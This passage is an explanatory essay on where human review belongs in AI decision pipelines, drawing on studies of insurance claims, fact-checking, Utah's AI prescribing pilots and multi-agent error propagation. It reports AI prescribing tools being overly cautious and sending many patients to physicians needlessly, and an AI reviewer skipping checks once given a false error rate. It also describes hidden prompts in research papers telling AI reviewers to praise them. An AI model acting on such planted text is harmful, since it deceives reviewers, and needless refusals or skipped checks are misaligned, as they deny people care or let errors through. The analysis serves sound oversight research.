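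In all three cases, outsiders who could read the whole document found the errors. They were opposing lawyers with a reason to check every citation and an academic who knew the field. A homeowner who receives a plausible refusal letter has neither the training nor the insurer's file to check it. The argument that no one will catch an error after the last step is therefore stronger for private decisions than for published ones, where a capable reader still may.

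### One mistake across many cases

A single model repeats its errors across similar cases. Suppose 2% of an insurer's invoices use an abbreviation that the model always misreads as "slow leak". The model will wrongly refuse those claims, which is 20 of every 1,000. Reviewers who each err at random on 2% of claims will also get about 20 wrong, but their errors will fall on different people for different reasons. A homeowner who resubmits a wrongly refused claim will probably get the right answer from another reviewer but the same wrong answer from the model.

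The problem can spread when many organisations use the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation separately but leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would, because its failures are correlated across organisations.

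Buying models from different vendors may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so shared errors may become a worse problem as models improve.

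Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had unrelated preferences, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the résumés, about 20% got none. The 0.3% figure is too low for human recruiters, because they share many opinions, some of them correct. The simulation did not include a market of human recruiters.

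Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that critics exaggerate the danger (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm, although sharing changes who the ten are. The argument assumes a fixed number of jobs. They acknowledge that if each firm instead hired everybody above a set score, a candidate would have a better chance of being hired somewhere when the algorithms differ.

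Insurers have no fixed number of claims to pay, so a fault in a widely used model could raise the number of wrongful refusals across the industry. But a homeowner cannot take the same claim to 20 insurers, so variety between companies helps a claimant less than a job applicant, and the homeowner needs a different judgement within the same company.

A repeated error is easier to find and fix, which is the better reply to the argument about repetition. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm's ranking. In the abbreviation example, an auditor who examines 100 randomly chosen finished claims has an 87% chance of finding at least one that the model misread. The insurer can then correct the model and search its past decisions for the same abbreviation. If human reviewers had instead made 20 random errors, finding one would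 not help the insurer find the other 19.

The reply is weaker for rare faults. If the abbreviation appears in one claim in 1,000, the same audit has less than a 10% chance of finding it. Somebody also has to carry out the audit, and people whose claims were already refused gain nothing unless the insurer reopens them. The AMA wants regular audits of AI review tools, with additional ones after significant changes to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. It asks for these audits in addition to physician review, but they would be even more necessary if physicians weren't reviewing the decisions.

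Hedden and Raghavan take another drawback of monoculture more seriously, the loss of varied judgements. Several different evaluators together can use more information than any one of them, provided that each is about as good as the single algorithm. Combining many algorithms into one could recover this benefit, but they are unsure whether that is practical. This is a good reason to have a person somewhere in a pipeline, if the person's errors differ from the model's, but a weaker reason to put the person last, because a person who works before the model also contributes a second judgement.

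### Instructions hidden in the file

People often write part of the material a model reads when it decides their cases. A language model receives both its instructions and the document it judges as text, so it may follow an instruction that somebody has planted in the document. Planted text that is invisible to human readers will not sway a person who reads the document directly, but a model that makes the final decision may act on it, and the result takes effect before anybody can notice anything odd.

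A documented case comes from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 draft papers, with lead authors at 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden text telling AI tools to review them favourably. A co-author at the South Korean university KAIST called this inappropriate and said the team would withdraw its paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. KAIST promised guidelines on AI use.

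ICML treated hiding prompts in a paper to get a favourable review from a language model as scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to use language models to produce reviews. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the conference compared this to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to accept one. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now bans the practice and allows the organisers to reject all of an author's submissions for it, even if some co-authors did not know about the prompt.

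One objection, which the bribery comparison itself raises, is that people can be corrupted or deceived too. A forged invoice may fool a claims handler as easily as a model. But a bribe corrupts one reviewer, whereas a hidden instruction that works on a model once may work again on every case that model decides until somebody fixes the weakness. A human last check offers some protection against this, but only if the reviewer reads the original document, because the hidden instruction may have distorted the model's summary.

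Naming a human reviewer also does not guarantee that a person reads the work. A co-author at Waseda University defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, later reported that 506 reviewers for ICML's 2026 conference had used language models in 795 reviews after explicitly agreeing not to. That was about 1% of all reviews, although the organisers say their method may have caught only the most careless cases. The organisers rejected 497 papers linked to these reviewers. They did not assess the quality of the reviews, so the episode shows that human review is hard to ensure, but not that these reviews were worse.

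### What the file leaves out

A person may also know something that nobody wrote down. Adam Rodman, a hospital physician, helped run a study of 76 emergency patients in Boston in which an OpenAI model matched or beat doctors' diagnoses at three stages of care. The model's lead was largest when patients arrived, when the least information was available. Even so, Rodman told Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that he doubts the technology can replace doctors.

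Rodman examines patients, hears the hesitation in their voices, and calls other people to find out more. The study used written records, so it could not measure what doctors learn that way. ACP has a similar concern about values. A patient's record may include every drug and test result but not the fact that the patient would accept a shorter life to avoid another month in hospital.

The reply is that this is a reason to gather the information earlier. Rodman's own account partly supports that reply, since he says models are very good at integrating information a physician has gathered, and at collecting information from patients verbally. A loss adjuster could visit the kitchen, note that the ceiling has no old water stains, and leave the decision to the model. If the model alone also does better than a person using it, as in the GPT-4 study of diagnosis, the person's observations are valuable,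 but there may be no benefit in giving them the final say.

Gathering all the information earlier works only if somebody knows in advance what will matter, and often that becomes clear only from the draft decision. If an insurance claim is refused in draft because of an "earlier leak", a person reading the draft can phone the plumber before the letter goes out, a check nobody would have thought to make earlier. A pipeline could let the model send the claim back to an earlier step with a question, but the model would have to recognise that something was missing. A reviewer with hundreds of files to clear in a day is also unlikely to phone the plumber.

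## The case for dividing cases between model and person

Selective automation lets the model decide some cases alone and sends the rest to people, so that they can spend longer on each. A reviewer with 20 files a day, for example, might have time to phone the plumber involved in a claim. An insurer using this approach has to choose which claims the model decides, and determine how low its error rate on those claims must be before checking them is no longer worth the time.

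### Which cases the model should keep

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) derives a rule for tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a policy covers a claim. The model gives each case a probability x that the answer is yes. If these probabilities are calibrated, a model that decides alone and picks the more likely answer is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which is 80% when x is 0.8 and 70% when x is 0.3.

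V(x) is the probability that a person gets the case right after seeing the model's score. The person can also read the file, so V(x) reflects whatever they make of the file and the score together. The rule is to automate a case if

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and otherwise to give it to a person. Suppose claims handlers who see a score of 0.9 decide 86% of those claims correctly. The model would get 90% right, so the insurer should let it decide them. If the handlers get 68% right at a score of 0.55, those claims should go to them.

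Handlers who reasoned perfectly would never do worse than the model, because they could adopt its answer whenever they had nothing better to go on. The rule therefore automates a case only where people give too much weight to their own opinion or too little to the model's. The insurer doesn't need to know which mistake people make, only how often they are right at each score. It must also assume that this accuracy, V(x), stays the same when it changes which claims people see.

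The rule chooses whichever of the model and the person is more accurate, even if neither is accurate enough. If handlers who see a score of 0.7 get 66% of those claims right, the rule assigns the claims to the model, which will get 30% of them wrong. The basic rule also counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally harmful. Agarwal and colleagues note that the method works for other objectives, and changing the objective can make a large difference. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, a model deciding alone should refuse a claim only when the chance that the policy covers it is below one in six, compared with one in two when the harms are equal.

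### A test on fact-checkers

The team tried the rule on 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. To get the scores, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, whether each statement was true or false. They took the probability it gave to "true" as the next word, then adjusted the results to match how often such statements were true. The generative model was therefore used as a predictive one, producing a score and no text.

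In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements. They saw the model's score, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. They got 73.5% right, while the model alone would have got 73.3%.

Although those averages are similar, people and the model did well on different statements. When the model's score was 0.5, it could do no better than chance, while people got 62% right. People did worse than the model at scores below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the rule automates those statements. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when its score was 0.5. They still overruled it too often, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves. They were wrong about 16% of the statements they called definitely true and 29% of those they called definitely false.

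The second stage compared five policies. New participants judged eight statements under each, and the team had already used the first stage to predict the results.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
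| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see a rough score with three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the score | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Automating the cases where the model was confident added 2.6 points to what people achieved when they could see its score. Once the model had taken those cases, showing people its score on the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. People learn almost nothing from a score near 0.5. The gain came almost entirely from giving each statement to the person or the model, whichever was better at it, rather than from having both work on the same statement.

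Dividing the cases also saved labour. People spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the score. Under the two policies with automation, the average fell to 20 seconds with the score and 16 without it. That is still about half an hour of work for every 100 statements, and it produced about one and a half more correct answers than the model would have given alone. This gain might justify the work for insurance claims but not for social media posts.

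A more elaborate design would have gained little more. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best statistical formula for combining each participant's opinion with the model's score would have reached 75.3%.

The close predictions are good evidence that V(x) is useful to measure, but weaker evidence of what an insurer would gain. The participants were members of the public, and the median one finished the first stage in 44 minutes. A claims handler who sees only the hardest files for a year may get better at them or tire of them, and either would change V(x). Every question had a true-or-false answer, while a claim can also end in part payment or a request for more evidence. Alex Moehring, one of the three economists, told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the findings concern AI that classifies, not generative AI. The team also calibrated the scores itself,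 so the results don't show whether a language model's own stated confidence deserves the same trust.

Whether people should see the score may depend on the job. Moehring also described a study of more than 225 radiologists, in which the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. Showing them its assessment did not change their accuracy on average. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, partly because they treated its reading of the X-ray as independent of their own. A hospital with such radiologists would do better to withhold the AI's opinion on uncertain cases, whereas withholding it made little difference with the fact-checkers.

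### When checking stops being worth the time

V(x) measures accuracy, but people's time also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), by an independent researcher, calculates when checking a model's drafts stops being worthwhile. The calculation uses three quantities, all in minutes: κ, the average time a reviewer takes to find an error; R, the time it takes to repair one; and D, the damage from an error that escapes review. Lijo writes the last as c, but c already stands for the correction rate here.

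Suppose the model gets a share q of its drafts wrong. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer has a chance of roughly 1/κ of finding it in the first minute, so across all drafts the chance is q/κ. Finding it saves D minutes of damage and costs R minutes of repair. The minute is worth spending only if q(D − R)/κ is more than 1, which means

q > κ/(D − R).

The first minute of review is the most useful, because the longer a reviewer looks, the less likely the draft is to still contain an undetected error. If that first minute isn't worth the reviewer's time, a longer review won't be either.

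In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs an average of 5 minutes to find an error and 10 to repair it, while a missed error takes 600 minutes to fix. With these figures, people should check a model's work only if its error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

When the model's error rate is above the threshold, a reviewer who spends the best amount of time on each draft lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts, however high that rate is. The best checking time is about 12 minutes if the model gets 10% of drafts wrong, and about 4 minutes if it gets 2% wrong. A better model therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. If the insurer attaches the plumber's invoice to each draft, and this cuts the average search from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of errors that get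 through also halves.

These results assume that each draft contains at most one error and that the reviewer never introduces an error into a correct draft. The second assumption matters a great deal, because the reviewer in the earlier insurance example made the results worse whenever the model's error rate was below about 3.8%. An insurer with that reviewer should find a more careful one or stop reviewing long before the rate falls to 0.85%.

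### How many audits it takes

An insurer has to audit a sample of finished decisions to estimate a model's error rate on the insurer's own claims. If k audits in a row find no error, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. Lowering that limit to 0.85% takes 352 audits without an error, because a model that got 0.85% of cases wrong would have only a 5% chance of passing them all.

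The number depends on the damage an error does. The table keeps Lijo's 5 and 10 minutes and changes only D.

| Cost of an escaped error | Error rate below which checking stops paying | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 29 |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 |
| 100 hours | 0.083% | About 3,600 |

An insurer could therefore stop reviewing small payments after a few dozen audits but still need thousands before it let the model refuse large claims. It would also have to count the harm to customers because, as Lijo points out, the harm from a missed error often falls on someone other than the reviewer. If the insurer counts only the hour its staff spend answering a complaint, and ignores the family living under a broken ceiling, it will stop checking while the model still gets nearly one claim in ten wrong.

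Even a good model that errs in only 0.4% of cases, less than half the 0.85% threshold, would get through 352 audits without an error only about a quarter of the time. After a single error, the insurer would need about 560 audits to reach the same conclusion. If the auditors miss half the errors, a clean sample of 352 shows only that the true rate is below about 1.7%, and the insurer would need about 700 clean audits to show that it is below 0.85%. The audits must all cover the same kind of case, because the insurer can learn little about storm damage from audits of burst pipes.

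### What happens when the error rate is wrong

Trusting a model too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, suppose the model gets more than about 8.5% of drafts wrong, and a reviewer believes errors are ten times rarer than they are. The reviewer spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the overall loss is 33.5 minutes once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about 7 minutes.

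Lijo tested a version of this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. The model checked one-page briefs containing nine financial figures from three companies, and it could look up each figure in the companies' official filings. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

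Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, the AI reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and lost 135 minutes to errors. Lijo then added a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified but still checked nothing.

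At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check was the correct decision, because the lookups would have taken 27 minutes to prevent an expected loss of 18 minutes. The reviewer also corrected the error whenever a lookup exposed one. The damage came from the false error rate, so whoever supplies that rate has considerable control over how much checking takes place. An insurer that takes the rate from the model's vendor gives the vendor that control.

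The test covered one model with planted errors, and the costs were written into its instructions. Lijo says it is not direct evidence about people. The fact-checkers, for comparison, worked 40% less when the model was certain, but they didn't stop checking. In one case from the same study, the audit rule favoured automation. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that drafted the briefs, made no errors of its own in 140 of them. That puts its error rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, well under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile at the stated costs, so nobody needed to review its work.

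### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying selective automation on patients. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to adults in the state. Patients scan their faces and answer questions about their medical history, and the software chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* explains that the software refers the patient to a physician if its confidence is too low to recommend a treatment.

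Supervision loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the software issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. KDXU reports that they do this weekly, while HealthDay reports that they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Physicians therefore stop reviewing prescriptions before they are issued after the hundredth patient, and the later checks are audits.

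If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, the state can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. If the first 500 are all correct, that limit falls to 0.6%. Given Lijo's figures of 5 minutes to find an error and 10 minutes to repair it, the state could justify ending review at the 3% limit if a wrong prescription does less than about three hours' worth of damage, and at the 0.6% limit if it does up to about 14 hours' worth.

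Three hours may well be enough for acne cream. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and pharmacies already sell some of the drugs without a prescription. The pilot also excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The same 100 patients would be far too few for a drug that could put someone in hospital.

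NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports Nolla's claim that its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. At 96% agreement, the chance of getting through 100 patients without a disagreement is about 2%. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which is plenty for an audit if an independent reviewer decided which answers were right. The pilot requires Nolla to report how often its software and the physicians agree. But a disagreement may be the physician's mistake, or a choice between two reasonable creams, so the state also needs a way to decide which disagreements count as errors and how many are too many.

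Utah's earlier pilot shows how difficult that is. In December 2025 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI would handle that class on its own. Finding no errors in 250 renewals would put the error rate below about 1.2%.

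In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot, but the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Physicians would begin reviewing renewals after the fact only once the AI had proved consistently safe, and would move to random samples only after it had proved safe again.

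Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In total, at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious.

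For every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about two that neither physician approved on the information available, and sent about nine to a physician unnecessarily. The two may not be errors, since a physician who wants more information may later approve the renewal. But the 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second physician looked only at cases that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but not the reverse. A fairer test would also send the second physician a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

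The state's own reports on safety are reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months, and the company had rated every reported disagreement as a minor-to-moderate risk or less. However, outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and the state has removed one drug from the list.

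Agreement between clinicians is a sensible standard, since no system can agree with every physician when physicians disagree among themselves. But if the physicians all miss the same problems, a system can meet that standard and still miss them too. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that Doctronic's tool is safe to use independently. The sample was small, and the reviewers were the company's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

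Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the system has been too cautious and that the company can tune it to approve more renewals. That would send fewer patients to a physician unnecessarily, but it would also let the AI alone decide borderline cases that physicians have so far handled. The completed audits would not cover those cases, so the count of clean audits should start again.

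### Asking a person about part of a case

An organisation can also divide the work within each case by having a person judge only the points where human judgement adds most. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find those points. An AI first scores every factor relevant to the decision. A person then scores a few of them, and a statistical model combines all the scores into a result.

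In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking a person about one factor is proportional to

β² × (variance of the person's score that the AI's scores don't explain),

where β measures how strongly that unexplained part affects the final result. A factor is worth a person's time only if it matters to the outcome and the AI can't already predict what the person would say. Suppose that, for an insurer, the unexplained variance is 4 for the repair cost and 1 for the cause of the leak, while β is 0.1 for the cost and 0.5 for the cause. Asking about the cost is worth 0.04 and asking about the cause is worth 0.25. The person should look at the cause, although the AI is less reliable about the cost.

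The team tried this on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They split peer review into ten aspects, such as clarity, novelty and the strength of the evidence, and tried to predict the average score human reviewers had given each paper. When they asked GPT-5-mini for an overall score, it was off by 1.9 points on average. A statistical model that used the AI's scores for the ten aspects was off by about 0.7, and adding the human judgement of one well-chosen aspect reduced the error to below 0.55.

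With two GPT models, human judgements of two or three aspects were enough to match predictions based on all ten. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores were less accurate, needed four or five. The method most often chose the strength of the evidence and the novelty of the work. Asking people about the aspects where they and the AI disagreed most gave worse results, as the insurance example would suggest. Choosing different aspects for each paper also gave worse results than using the same ones for every paper, probably because 3,400 papers were too few to learn a more complicated rule.

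These savings may be smaller in practice, because no reviewer answered only two or three questions. Tan and colleagues had a language model extract the ten human judgements from reviews that people had already written in full, and they call the experiment an offline approximation. The judgements also came from the same reviews as the scores they were used to predict, so the study shows how well a few of a reviewer's opinions predict their verdict, not whether the verdict was right.

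Getting a fifth of the information from a reviewer will also probably take more than a fifth of the time a full review takes. A reviewer has to read most of a paper to judge whether its evidence supports its claims, and could then probably score the other aspects in a few minutes. The method should save more time where a person can settle the important point from one document. In the burst-pipe claim, a handler could read the invoice, record that there was no earlier leak, and skip the rest of the file.

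Tan and colleagues conclude that AI should not make high-stakes decisions autonomously, but should direct people's attention to where it is most useful. In their experiment, however, people contributed earlier and a statistical formula produced the final score. This resembles having a person work before the model, which is the recommended order under Zhong's rule when the last step adds few errors of its own.

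## Whether errors made early can still be caught at the end

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, each step gets 95% of cases right, and no step corrects another's errors. If the errors are independent, only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of cases come through correctly. An insurer could test each step separately, find every result satisfactory, and still decide about 40% of claims wrongly.

Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, give this 60% figure for their own ten-stage pipeline, which uses Anthropic's Claude to help carry out systematic reviews, but they argue that it substantially overstates the problem. People make decisions at five points and can correct errors there. Many errors also don't compound. For example, if screening wrongly rejects a study, the analysis will lack that study, but the pipeline won't misread the others as a result. Finally, ordinary statistical software does the calculations,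 so no language model can hallucinate at that step. Lin and Yeh have not yet measured their pipeline's accuracy, so they can't say how far above 60% it is.

The effect of correction is easy to calculate. If every step has the same new-error rate n and correction rate c, and no case starts with an error, the error rate after k steps is

n/(n + c) × [1 − (1 − c − n)^k].

If each step in a pipeline introduces an error into 5% of the correct cases it receives and corrects no earlier errors, 40% of cases are wrong after ten steps. If each step also corrects 30% of the errors it receives, only 14% are wrong after ten steps, and adding more steps hardly changes that.

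The final error rate also depends on whether the steps fail independently. If 5% of claims have illegible invoices and every step fails on exactly those claims, the other 95% still come through correctly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks, calls the assumption that errors compound independently "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The evidence it reviews suggests that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

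The simple calculation can also be too optimistic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, looking up one number in a list at each turn and adding it. The team then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Models made more new errors when their history contained more errors. Even with a perfect history, they were less accurate at the hundredth turn than at the first, so a test of one step can understate the error rate later. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes, so this problem may matter less in newer systems.

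When early errors cause later ones, more is wrong by the end of the run, and it is harder to correct. The share of flawless runs stays the same, because a run stops being flawless at its first error. The outcome therefore depends heavily on c, and on whether c stays the same as an error moves through the pipeline.

### A false figure passes through four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether early errors can still be caught at the end of a pipeline that writes financial analyses. The pipeline has four agents, each a language model with an assigned role. A researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a writer turns the results into a short report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent after the first sees only the text the previous one produced.

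In one example, the researcher reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when it was really $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% over the previous year. The writer says that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, who has no filing to check the report against, approves it as well structured and soundly reasoned.

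On these figures, the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion, so costs had fallen by about 4%. Replacing $71.2 billion with the right number in the finished report would still leave the percentage, the headwinds and the explanation wrong.

The Boeing figure, which is 12.8% too high, is only an illustration. The false dollar amounts in the experiment were off by 15% to 40%. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures across 140 questions about real filings, right after the researcher agent finished. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all four roles. Two detectors then examined each agent's output. One was a model judge, GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without access to the correct figures. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

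| Output examined | Model judge | Program with correct figures | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. It fell somewhat less when the writer turned the calculations into prose, and the reviewer's edits made little difference. At the end, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) escaped both detectors.

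Even the program with the correct figures missed about a third of the errors at the end. Singh and Pawar treat this program as the theoretical limit of detection, but the model judge caught some errors it missed. A program that matches numbers can't necessarily detect that a rise of 8.3% comes from a false total, whereas a person with the filing and a calculator could work it out. Some of the missed errors may no longer have been in the final text, since neither detector can flag a figure the writer left out.

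A better model judge catches more errors but has the same difficulty. Singh and Pawar gave four other models the researcher's output, where errors are easiest to find. The weakest, Meta's Llama-3-70B, caught 51.4% of the errors, and the strongest, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87.0%. The models caught 71% to 98% of the false percentages but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts, because a wrong cost can look plausible for a large company. A newer model's training data might include Boeing's published costs, but it could not include what a plumber wrote on one homeowner's invoice.

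### Checks at every handover

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the pipeline on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. In the second, a program checked the finished report against reference figures. In the third, the same program ran after every agent and passed its corrections to the next agent.

| Result | No checks | One check at the end | Checks at every handover |
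|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison can't support this, because the check at the end could flag errors but not correct them. That check should therefore leave as many errors as no check, and the difference of 2.3 percentage points between the two is probably chance. A real reviewer at the end can usually change the output or send it back.

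In the first experiment, the program with the correct figures flagged 67.1% of errors at the end. If a final reviewer could find and fix that share of the errors that survive without checks, about 20% would remain, not far above the 16.2% that the handover checks left. This is a rough estimate, because the two experiments used different models and the calculation assumes that every repair succeeds. Still, the end check may have done poorly more because it was weak than because it came last.

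It is also uncertain whether handover checks lower quality. Reports with handover checks scored 0.51 points lower than those with an end check, and Singh and Pawar treat this as a real loss. Yet reports with an end check scored 0.28 points higher than those with no checks, even though the end check changed nothing. If chance could produce that difference, it could also explain why reports with handover checks scored 0.23 points lower than those with no checks. The scorer also judged internal consistency without knowing which figures were true, so a coherent report about nonexistent headwinds at Boeing could have scored well.

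In 87 of 266 interventions, however, the program removed a false figure and the next agent didn't insert the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. An insurer's letter that gives no cause of damage is better than one that gives a false cause, but somebody has to complete it before it goes out.

Singh and Pawar recommend putting the first check between the researcher and the analyst, where the program flagged 75.4% of errors, compared with 51.7% at the next handover and 10.7% at the last. They infer that nearly 90% of errors have become undetectable by the last handover. But these rates are shares of all 346 errors, including those that earlier checks had removed. Only 24.6% of the false figures remained in the writer's text, so the last check flagged roughly two-fifths of what was left.

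The first check also did less than its detection rate suggests. After it, 70.2% of the false figures still appeared in the analyst's work, compared with 92.2% in the pipeline without checks. That 22-point gap is about half the gap at the end of the pipeline, and most of the other half appeared at the next step. Singh and Pawar didn't test the first check alone, so their experiment can't show whether it would do nearly as well as all three.

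Some of those remaining figures may have appeared only as values that the analyst had rejected. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how much it can matter to separate the errors an agent reports from the errors it makes. An earlier version of the paper reported that agents planning a trip hallucinated more when they saw each other's full outputs. However, the judge may have marked an agent wrong for noting that the booking record listed one city while the task specified another. In a later set of runs, the original scoring gave an increase of 26.5 percentage points, but counting only what agents themselves asserted gave a decrease of about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Rodrigues has withdrawn the claim that errors spread, although the new labels also came from language models and people have not yet checked them.

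Another study supports checks during the work, but not specifically early ones. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising agents across 260 configurations. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and unchecked, and 4.4-fold when a central agent validated their work before combining it. The separate agents weren't passing work along a chain, so the comparison tests whether having a validator helps, not when it should act.

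### Errors that nobody planted

All the false figures in Singh and Pawar's pipeline entered at the beginning, which gave early checks an advantage. No check at a handover between steps can catch an error made in the last step. The invented references in Deloitte's report, for instance, seem to have entered during formatting, after any check on the original research would have finished.

The program also had reference figures for each question. An insurer has no such list, so its check would have to find the right entry in the file, which is harder than finding a matching number. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numerical claims in research papers written by AI agents. They found that about four in five unsupported numbers existed in the agents' own files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a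 number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these.

In an insurance claim for a burst pipe, the extraction step could copy the date of an earlier repair instead of the date of the burst. Checking that the date appears in the file would not catch the error, because the repair date is in the file too. A useful check has to establish what each date refers to.

Natural errors also seem to start early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, most of them on question-answering tasks. The error that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run, in cases where the team could measure its position.

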